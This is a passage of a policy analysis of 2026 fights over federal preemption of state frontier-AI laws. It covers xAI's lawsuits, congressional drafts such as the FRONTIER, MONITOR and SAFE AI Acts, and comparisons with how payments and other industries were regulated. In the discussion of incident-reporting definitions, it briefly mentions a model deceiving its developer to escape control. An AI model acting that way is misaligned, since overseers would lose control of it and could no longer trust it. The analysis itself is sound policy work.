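The OCC's letter to Fidelity's new bank was also just an agency's opinion, but it was based on the National Bank Act, and Congress has passed no comparable statute on AI.

The threat to withhold funding has a similar weakness. Congress controls federal spending, so an agency can attach only the conditions that a programme's statute allows. The Senate had voted five months earlier to remove an AI condition on broadband money, and a state could cite that vote in court as evidence that Congress had not authorised such a condition. Even if the condition were valid, a state could keep its law and give up the money.

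In July 2026, the Trump administration issued a proposal against state AI laws and singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Colorado had already repealed the ban.

### Colorado and Minnesota in court

The Justice Department's intervention in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado was the administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. xAI had brought six constitutional claims, including that the state's AI bias law would violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice.

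The federal complaint relied on the Equal Protection Clause, which limits how governments may treat people differently by race or sex. The Justice Department objected that Colorado required companies to prevent even unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Relying on the clause made it easy for the department to join the case, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an unconditional right to enter an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the public. The judge granted the department's request the day it was filed.

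A ruling on that ground would have had little effect on the frontier laws. California's requirement that companies publish a safety plan does not make them treat anyone differently by race or sex, so the task force would need another argument against it.

The court has not ruled on any of this. EPIC, a privacy group that supports state AI laws, thinks Colorado's narrower replacement law may make some or all of the claims moot.

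The April pause in enforcement also covers the replacement law, so xAI has delayed enforcement without winning any of its claims. The pause bars investigations as well as penalties, according to the docket tracked by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and it protects any violation that occurs before it ends. If the judge rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction on 1 June 2027, a company that sold rental-scoring software without the required documentation that February could never be penalized for the sale.

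xAI did worse in Minnesota, which banned "nudification" tools that generate realistic nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The company sued on First Amendment grounds on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect. The Justice Department supported it again, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported. On 4 September the judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

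### The June 2026 draft: a three-year override

Only Congress could override state AI laws, which the executive order could not do. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had favoured more oversight, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which combined an override with federal rules. Legislators publish discussion drafts to collect comments before introducing a bill, and the drafts have no legal force.

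The draft would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They would also have had to hire private auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, puts CAISI's proposed budget at $100 million a year, up from $15 million.

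In exchange, states would have lost for three years the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, meaning it would replace them with similar federal duties. Any state's attorney general could have chosen to receive the developers' confidential reports and enforce the federal rules. Ohio's attorney general, who now has no frontier law to enforce, would have gained power, while California would have lost its own statute.

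Trahan's office also said the draft would displace a California law on summaries of training data and part of another on watermarks. The draft would have left in place laws on the use of AI, product liability and civil rights.

The line between development and use is less clear than that list implies. The draft defined development to include training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate, which a federal statute barred states from doing. California won the later case about pig confinement, but the producers in that case had no such statute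 to rely on.

By that reasoning, a state law for chatbot companies could count as a rule on development if a company could obey it only by retraining its model. Bullock thinks the draft might have displaced child safety laws such as Idaho's, and would almost certainly have displaced Colorado's new law on automated decisions and parts of a Texas law that bans developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. A court might have left in place the duties Colorado places on landlords, which look more like rules on use, but companies would have had to litigate to find out.

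The federal duties also differed from the state ones they would have replaced. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm. A developer would therefore have had to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, which the state laws do not require. But the definition did not cover a model deceiving its developer to escape control, which the state laws do.

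Industry, labour and civil society groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that, as written, it would do more harm than good because its override of state laws was so broad.

### From a ceiling to a floor

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the override when they introduced a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation explained that the bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally left the regulation of deployment and use to the states. This was close to Bullock's earlier recommendation that Congress displace only the kind of state rule it replaces.

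The House did not vote on it. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

By early December Congress had three main proposals for frontier AI, and none would override stronger state laws. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

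| Proposal | Who would test models | Government's main power | Republican sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan) | Private verification organisations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | None |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Private verification organisations | Must approve an advanced model before release | None |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets safety standards and can block release | Celeste Maloy of Utah |

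The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities, and could stop fully automated AI research by requiring a set level of human oversight. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

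The MONITOR Act comes closest to a payments licence, because a company would need permission that the government could refuse. But a developer would need approval for each advanced model, whereas a money transmitter applies once for its whole business in a state.

A federal floor lets states set stricter rules, while a federal ceiling prevents them from doing so. If Congress required incident reports within 72 hours, Illinois could shorten its own deadline to 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy wants to leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

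A federal floor does little to reduce repeated work. A developer with federal approval for a model would still have to file in New York and pay for Illinois's audit, much as a money transmitter registers with FinCEN and then applies for its state licences. That may explain why Obernolte is not on the revised bill, from which Trahan dropped the override, though she says the two are still talking.

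### What the midterms change

Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but sees a chance of a federal standard.

The most direct effect is that Republicans will lose the use of reconciliation in January and will need Democratic support to bring any override to a vote. The moratorium got as far as it did because the majority party writes the reconciliation bill and can pass it without the other party's votes. Republicans control Congress until 3 January, when the late 2026 proposals and the PACE Act will lapse.

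Democrats will also be limited in what they can pass, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the president can veto them. Under a federal floor that overrode no state laws, Republicans would be accepting new federal duties without any relief from state ones, so a limited override could return to win their votes.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is well placed to lead it. In October she proposed federal safety standards and an independent audit before any covered model's release (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Her plan would require much more than the three state laws do, and a developer could not comply just by republishing its California framework.

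### How the state laws make room for a federal standard

California, New York and Illinois wrote their frontier AI laws expecting that Congress might act. Each law has an interoperability provision. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains how these provisions work.

1. A state agency identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter.
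2. A developer that wants to use the federal standard files a declaration with the state.
3. From then on, the developer meets the state requirement by complying with the federal one.
4. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also violates state law.

In California and New York, developers can substitute compliance with federal requirements only for reports of critical safety incidents. Illinois also allows this for the safety framework and the independent audit. A developer could therefore use a federal audit in place of the Illinois one, but would still have to write a safety framework for California even if a federal rule covered safety frameworks.

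The state agency has considerable discretion in the first step. Suppose a federal reporting rule used the June draft's definition of an incident. New York could accept the rule because it covers thefts that harm nobody, or reject it because it omits models that deceive their developers. If California decided the other way, the developer would still have to follow two systems.

The provisions could also help the states in court. If a federal statute has no clause on state law, a company can argue that the statute displaces state law by implication. It may argue, for example, that the two laws conflict because nobody can obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress wanted. A developer could hardly argue that Illinois's audit prevented it from following a federal audit rule if Illinois had accepted the federal audit instead. Morrison Foerster concludes that the provisions weaken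 the case for implied preemption.

The defence has gaps because a state agency may not have recognised the federal standard, and in California and New York the provision does not cover frameworks. The fourth step may even create a conflict. If Congress allowed only a federal agency to enforce the standard, a developer could argue that a state has no authority to punish it for breaking a federal rule.

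Courts also recognise a second kind of implied preemption, in which federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law on the subject. Bullock cites the Atomic Energy Act, which courts read as displacing state rules on the construction and operation of nuclear plants, though not every state law that affects them. If Congress built a system that thorough for frontier AI, Illinois could not keep its own system in force by offering to accept federal audits. An interoperability provision also does not protect a state from a clause that expressly overrides its law, as the clause in the June draft would have done.

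### The case for a single rule and the case against

Obernolte and Trahan argue in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that the risks of the most advanced models cross state lines, because companies build the models in one state and people use them in all 50. They say that Ohio residents should have the same protection as California residents, and that developers should not have to follow dozens of legal regimes.

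Bullock adds an argument about expertise. Illinois requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but its law does not explicitly empower the state to define those standards by rule. Because developers pay the auditors, he expects auditors to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, revoke the licences of lax ones, and set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. California cannot set such a minimum, and Bullock says xAI meets the state's law with a framework that describes the company's practices only in general terms.

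Bullock also cites a case in which the government acted without a federal AI statute. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone. Congress did not design those powers for AI, and Anthropic had no proper chance to contest the decision first. Bullock wants a statute that sets out when the government may do this. His argument supports a federal law but does not require Congress to override state laws.

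Most opponents of an override also want federal rules. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that states could exceed. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, had called the June draft's override a "generational mistake" and described the states as a backstop while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

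The main disagreement is over whether Congress would keep a national rule up to date. If it could revise the rule every year, states would lose little by giving up theirs. But few AI bills have even reached a vote, so there is little reason to expect that. Bullock fears that an override would freeze a framework written for 2026 models and prevent states from responding in 2027, 2028 and 2029. The three-year limit in the June draft would have contained that damage, though three years is a long time in the AI industry.

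Supporters of an override fairly reply that states can also regulate too early, and companies may then organise themselves around a bad rule that legislators find hard to remove. Bullock partly accepts this argument. Colorado's first AI law could have become an example if the state had not replaced it before it took effect. But the frontier laws give little reason to override state laws urgently, because they cost large developers little and so far mainly require documents.

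On this evidence, an override is easiest to defend when Congress replaces a state duty with one at least as strong. The July version of the FRONTIER Act came close to that in scope. The moratorium was the opposite case. The June draft fell in between, since it offered strong rules on catastrophic risk in exchange for an override that might have displaced child safety laws without replacing them.

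### An override sought before there was a system to replace

States had licensed payments companies for more than a century before the GENIUS Act displaced any of their licences, whereas the House voted to override state AI laws before any state had enacted a law on frontier AI. Colorado and other states had passed AI laws by then, but these were not comparable to the 49 separate licensing systems that money transmitters face.

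Electricity falls between the two. As Bullock describes, states began to take over its regulation from cities in 1907, the year of New Jersey's money transmission statute. In 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales, Congress gave the federal government authority over wholesale trade between states and left retail sales to the states. By then, legislators could see which part of the business crossed state lines.

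Because the attempt to override state AI laws came early, the groups fighting over it differed from those in payments. CSBS represents payments regulators whose agencies rely on licensing fees. No AI agency had fees to lose in 2025, so attorneys general and legislators led the states' defence. AI developers also had less reason than the largest transmitters to tolerate the state system, because they had no expensive state licences to protect.

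It also meant that Congress had little to copy. By June 2026 it had California's transparency law, which was then less than a year old. Bullock found that the Great American AI Act took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from that law. Had the moratorium passed, California could not have enforced its law, and the drafters would have had no working state model to borrow from.

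The threat of an override may have made state AI laws more alike, just as the OCC's fintech charter seems to have pushed payments regulators to share licence reviews. New York moved its law closer to California's in the months after the executive order. The order was probably one of several influences, since New York's governor had other reasons to compromise, including the developers' objections to the original bill.

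## How far the comparison between payments and AI holds

Congress let the states license money transmitters for more than a century, yet it overrode Vermont's law on labelling genetically modified food 28 days after that law took effect. One industry's history can't show which outcome is more common when states regulate a national market first. The table therefore compares payments with six other industries that began under state rules.

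| Industry | States acting | Did their rules conflict? | Federal rule | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emissions | California, with several others preparing | Not yet | National standards, with a waiver for California | 10 years (1957 to 1967) |
| Food labels | Many; 11 labelling bills became law in 1990 | Yes | National label, which states may also enforce | A few years after state bills multiplied |
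| Genetically modified food | Vermont; Connecticut and Maine had conditional laws | Not yet | Weaker national disclosure rule | 2 years (2014 to 2016) |
| Securities offerings | 47 before the first federal statute | Yes | Federal review alone for certain offerings | 85 years (1911 to 1996) |
| Mortgage originators | Many before 2008, all 50 afterwards | Uneven standards | Minimum standards; states still issue the licences | 48 states complied in about a year |
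| Data breach notices | All 50 | They differ, but a company can usually obey all of them | None | Still state law after more than 20 years |
| Money transmission | 49 | Mostly repetitive | Optional federal approval for some companies | 118 years (1907 to 2025) |

These cases can help explain why Congress overrode state law in some industries and not in others. We can't use them to estimate how often it does so, because they are well-documented cases rather than a random sample.

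### What moved Congress in other industries

Carmakers tolerated California's emission rules while they applied in only one state, but asked for federal standards once New York began to consider its own, according to an interview in BloombergQuint's *Why California Goes Its Own Way on the Environment* (2018). A federal health official had already warned Congress in 1965 that with separate rules in Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania, "You would go out of your mind". In 1967 Congress barred states from setting standards for new cars but let California apply for waivers, because it had acted first and had unusually bad smog, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). California has since received more than 100 waivers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025).

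Since 1977 other states have been allowed to adopt California's car standards if they copy them exactly. A 1990 amendment bars them from any rule that would make manufacturers build a "third vehicle", different from both the California and federal versions. A similar clause for AI would let New York copy California's safety framework rule but would stop Illinois from requiring an audit that California doesn't.

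Food companies would support the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 only if it made labelling rules uniform across states, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Food Labeling* (1992). The Food and Drug Administration had tracked 118 state bills on food labelling in 1989 and another 109 in 1990. Companies said they couldn't print a separate label for each state because one warehouse often served several states. One large processor estimated that its legal fights with a single state cost about $10 million, according to the National Academies' *Issues Raised by States, Consumers, and Industry*. The study's committee called the industry's figures largely anecdotal.

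State officials told the same committee that they had become so involved in food labelling because the FDA was failing to enforce its own rules. Congress answered both complaints by imposing a national label but letting states enforce it in court after giving the FDA 30 days' notice. States could also ask for exemptions to meet particular local needs, and they kept their own nutrition label rules until the FDA wrote the federal ones.

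Congress handled genetically modified food less carefully. Connecticut and Maine had passed labelling laws that would take effect only if enough other states joined them, and about half the states had bills or ballot initiatives pending. The federal act of July 2016 displaced all such laws immediately. Under the federal rule that replaced them, companies can put the information behind a digital link. The Agriculture Department can audit records and publish its findings but cannot order a recall, and the act provided no civil penalties. *The National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) gives 1 January 2022 as the date for mandatory compliance, so for more than five years shoppers had neither Vermont's label nor a compulsory federal one.

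Securities regulation comes closest to payments regulation. Kansas passed the first state law on selling stocks and bonds in 1911, and 46 other states followed before Congress acted in 1933. Companies then had to satisfy both federal and state regulators, as transmitters do. Many states went beyond requiring disclosure and judged whether an offering was fair to investors, a practice called merit review. In 1996 Congress ended state registration and review for specified offerings, according to a later survey by the SEC, the federal securities regulator. About 40 states still used merit review in 1997, according to an SEC count quoted by the law professor Campbell.

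The boundary in securities law is still moving. The SEC has proposed extending the override to every offering registered with it, including complex investments that don't trade on an exchange. NASAA (2026), the association of state securities regulators, told a congressional committee in August that the proposal lacked evidence.

In the SAFE Act of July 2008, Congress gave the states one year to license mortgage loan originators, the people who take mortgage applications and negotiate terms, or two years if their legislatures met only every second year (NAFCU's *The S.A.F.E. Act*). If a state failed to do so, the federal housing department would run a licensing system there, as HUD's *SAFE Mortgage Licensing Act* (2011) explains. According to National Mortgage News' *SAFE Act adopted in 48 states*, 48 states had complied by 8 August 2009. The rest did so later.

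In 1994 Congress only urged states to pass uniform money transmission laws, and ten states adopted the resulting model act over roughly the next two decades. The SAFE Act's threat of federal replacement is probably much of the reason more states acted on it, but it had other advantages too. The housing crisis had just discredited uneven licensing, and states could use NMLS and a model law that CSBS had helped write. The main AI proposals in Congress would create a federal regulator instead of giving states a similar deadline.

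Data breach notification laws show that differing state rules can last even without a strong regulator defending them. In 2002, California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data is stolen. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) finds such laws in all 50 states, with different deadlines, definitions and remedies. Wisconsin allows 45 days, while most states require notice within a "reasonable" time, according to *A Legal Guide to Privacy and Data Security 2026* (2026). A company can usually comply with all of these laws by notifying everyone early.

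Incident reports under the frontier AI laws work in much the same way. On that evidence, different reporting deadlines alone are unlikely to force Congress to act. Congress may still act on breach notices in a wider privacy law. Paul, Weiss' *The SECURE Data Act* warns that the bill of that name could displace many state claims over breaches.

### The usual pattern, and why payments broke it

Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) studied earlier technologies in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. They found that Congress has mostly overridden state laws to keep conflicting rules from splitting a national industry, to restrain a single state with an unusual rule, or to use federal expertise. It has usually replaced state rules with a federal one and has rarely taken over a whole subject. A deal on a federal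 rule is most likely after conflicting state laws have started to multiply but before they are entrenched, when companies fear additional state rules more than a single federal one.

Payments seemed to meet these conditions. Fu and Phillips-Robins themselves list payments among the markets where fragmented rules make a service less valuable to everyone, and Knight concluded in 2017 that money transmission had become far more national. Yet Congress did not act while conditions were favourable.

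Much of the difference comes from what the rules require. A carmaker facing 50 emission standards would have had to design different cars, whereas a transmitter can offer the same app in 49 states and file separate paperwork in each, which a large company can afford. State regulators also removed some of the duplication, and no transmitter's failure has damaged the economy as bad mortgages did in 2008. Congress eventually displaced some state payment licences for stablecoins, a new product on which state rules were less entrenched.

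Fu and Phillips-Robins mostly examined technologies on which Congress had acted. Their study can therefore explain how Congress comes to override state rules, but not how often it leaves them alone, as it has with data breach notices.

In September 2025, the Carnegie paper concluded that the feared chaos of conflicting state AI laws had not arrived. Since then, three states have passed frontier AI laws, and Colorado has replaced the broad act that the paper considered the most likely outlier. Apart from Illinois's audit requirement, the frontier laws mostly overlap. The pattern the paper describes suggests that companies would have more reason to seek a single rule if several states wrote different audit requirements.

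Thierer and Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the Abundance Institute, object to such comparisons in an article on the R Street Institute website. They say that even the richest laboratories could not afford to train a model to two standards, and that a small change in training can alter a model's behaviour everywhere. This would be a strong argument against a state law that dictated how companies train models, which would put developers in the position of the carmakers of 1967. But a company can publish a safety plan, hire an auditor or change how a chatbot answers users in one state without retraining its model. Thierer and Frazier accept that some state rules may leave the national product unchanged, though they think the line is hard to draw.

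### Customers' money and harm that crosses borders

When a transmitter fails, each state can identify the residents who are owed money and use a bond to help repay them. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the victims might live in states that had never regulated its developer, and no bond could compensate for the loss.

Fu and Phillips-Robins cite an economic theory that the most local government able to manage a problem, and to bear the full effects of its own rules, should regulate it. Colorado can come close to meeting that standard when it regulates software that scores rental applications in Denver, but not when it regulates a frontier model, because the benefits of a safety rule, and much of its cost, fall outside the state. This makes federal rules on model development more likely than the history of payments regulation suggests, but it hardly changes the outlook for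 state laws on the use of AI.

Knight also questions the fairness of a large state effectively setting the rules for a national market, because people elsewhere must live with decisions by officials they can't vote out. At present Ohioans benefit from California's safety plans and give up nothing for them, so they have little reason to complain. They would have more reason if California began to restrict what models could do.

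Payments crossed borders too, however. The immigrant banks of 1907 existed to send money abroad, and most states' reserve rules protect customers everywhere, yet state licensing survived. This suggests that cross-border effects alone don't displace state law. They matter more in AI because a state can repair much of the damage after a transmitter fails, but it would have to prevent an AI catastrophe.

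### A handful of developers instead of hundreds of licensees

Nearly 600 companies hold money transmitter licences, while the main duties in the frontier AI laws fall on a handful of developers that can easily afford to comply. Congress is therefore less likely to hear from hundreds of small companies that the AI laws are ruining them, so those laws are more likely to last.

The car industry is a counterexample. It also had few companies, which probably made it easier to organise, and it won a national standard soon after other states began to copy California. But carmakers were trying to avoid a costly change to their products, and a frontier developer has no comparable reason to oppose a filing requirement in New York.

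Laws on the use of AI could affect far more companies than either the frontier laws or payments licensing. In this they resemble food labelling, where about 20,000 manufacturers used at least 77,600 labels. Few states have passed their own versions of Colorado's law so far, but if many did, companies across the country would have reason to ask for one rule.

### Counting reserves and testing models

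A payments examiner can check a company's net worth against a legal minimum, but AI regulators have no comparable calculation. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) pointed to "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom requested.

A regulator that refuses a licence needs a standard it can defend in court, and states accept each other's examinations more readily when two examiners would reach the same figure. If New York concluded from a test that a model would not give dangerous help with a pathogen and Illinois disagreed, they could not settle the matter by checking a calculation, as they could in a payments examination. This difference makes a payments-style licence less likely in the near term and disclosure and audits more likely, whether states or Congress write the rules.

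Solvency can also be harder to judge than it looks, as the dispute over whether stablecoins count as tangible assets showed. And regulators in other fields have started before their methods were mature. Members of Congress defended California's waiver partly because the state could serve as a laboratory for controlling car emissions. But an engineer can measure a car's exhaust, while someone testing a model must infer how it will behave in untested situations.

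That gap may narrow. Bommasani and colleagues recommend rules that produce evidence, including outside evaluations and reports of harm after release. If those reports show which tests predict real incidents, a regulator could make those tests a minimum standard. The weakness of today's tests is therefore a reason to expect a licence later rather than to rule one out.

### Old agencies and new offices

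State payments regulators have trained examiners and years of company reports, while New York's AI office has yet to receive its first disclosure statement. Fu and Phillips-Robins expect federal agencies to attract technical staff more easily than states. They point to the FDA, which employs thousands of scientists, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Judged by expertise alone, AI is more likely than payments to end up under federal supervision.

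States have more expertise in regulating money transmitters than AI partly because they have been doing it for longer. New Jersey's banking commissioner had no experience of licensing transmitters in 1907. States gained expertise by examining companies, and licensing fees helped to pay for it. California likewise began regulating car emissions almost a decade before the federal government had a programme.

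Without examiners of their own, however, the new AI offices will learn mainly from what companies and auditors write. The federal government also has less AI expertise than the comparison with the FDA suggests. In 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins thought the United States had a long way to go to match Britain's AI Security Institute.

The FDA's record with food labels shows that a regulator needs more than scientists to be strong. An advisory committee found in 1991 that the agency had not enforced its rules vigorously for a decade, and that doing so was the best way to deter inconsistent state laws. Florida's agriculture commissioner called the states the "foot soldiers" of label enforcement. The gap in expertise is therefore a better argument for federal standards that states help to enforce than for a federal agency acting alone.

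### Products that change faster than statutes

Money transmitters still move customers' money, as immigrant banks did, so an old legal definition can cover a phone app. The frontier AI laws rely partly on a computing threshold, which may go out of date much sooner. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to be ready to replace such measures as well as update the numbers.

AI changes quickly, so an early federal override of state laws is risky. If Congress displaced state AI laws in mid-2027 and the federal rule then took as long as the one on genetically modified food, companies would not have to follow it until late 2032, by which time frontier models will have changed a great deal.

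In his 2025 law review article *Federalism & Algorithms*, Rubenstein sees this uncertainty as a reason to let states act. He argues that Americans don't agree on what AI policy should achieve, that "too little friction can be as dangerous as too much", and that disagreement between governments leaves room to experiment and correct mistakes.

State laws can also become outdated, since each legislature has to amend its own copy of the shared text. Congress can act quickly when it wants to, as it did when it overrode Vermont's law, but the federal replacement took years to build. The nutrition label law avoided that gap by leaving state rules in force until the federal ones were ready, and a three-year time limit like the one in the June 2026 draft would reduce the problem. Because AI changes quickly, a permanent override that takes effect all at once is less likely to work well, which gives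 legislators a reason to prefer one that takes effect in stages or expires.

### National security

The federal government has had an interest in payments for security reasons since at least the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, but it left rules on reserves, bonds and licences to the states. Congress later made it a federal crime to transmit money without a required state licence. State licensing served the federal interest by helping federal officials find out whose money was moving.

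Nuclear power developed differently. After World War II, Congress created a single federal commission to both promote and regulate it. Serious accidents in Idaho in 1961 and Michigan in 1966 added to the pressure for an independent regulator. The danger came from the reactor itself, so a state safety regulator would have decided the same question as the federal one.

Frontier AI is closer to nuclear power in this respect. Federal agencies hold classified knowledge about some of the threats state laws address, and a private auditor in Illinois may never see it. Fu and Phillips-Robins call national security an obvious starting point for Congress. Of all the differences between payments and AI, this is the strongest argument for a federal regime to regulate the development of advanced models.

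Congress need not displace every state rule on the subject. When the Commerce Department used its export control powers to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, California's frontier law remained in force. A federal laboratory could test whether a model helps people build weapons while California protects employees who report that their company hid the results.
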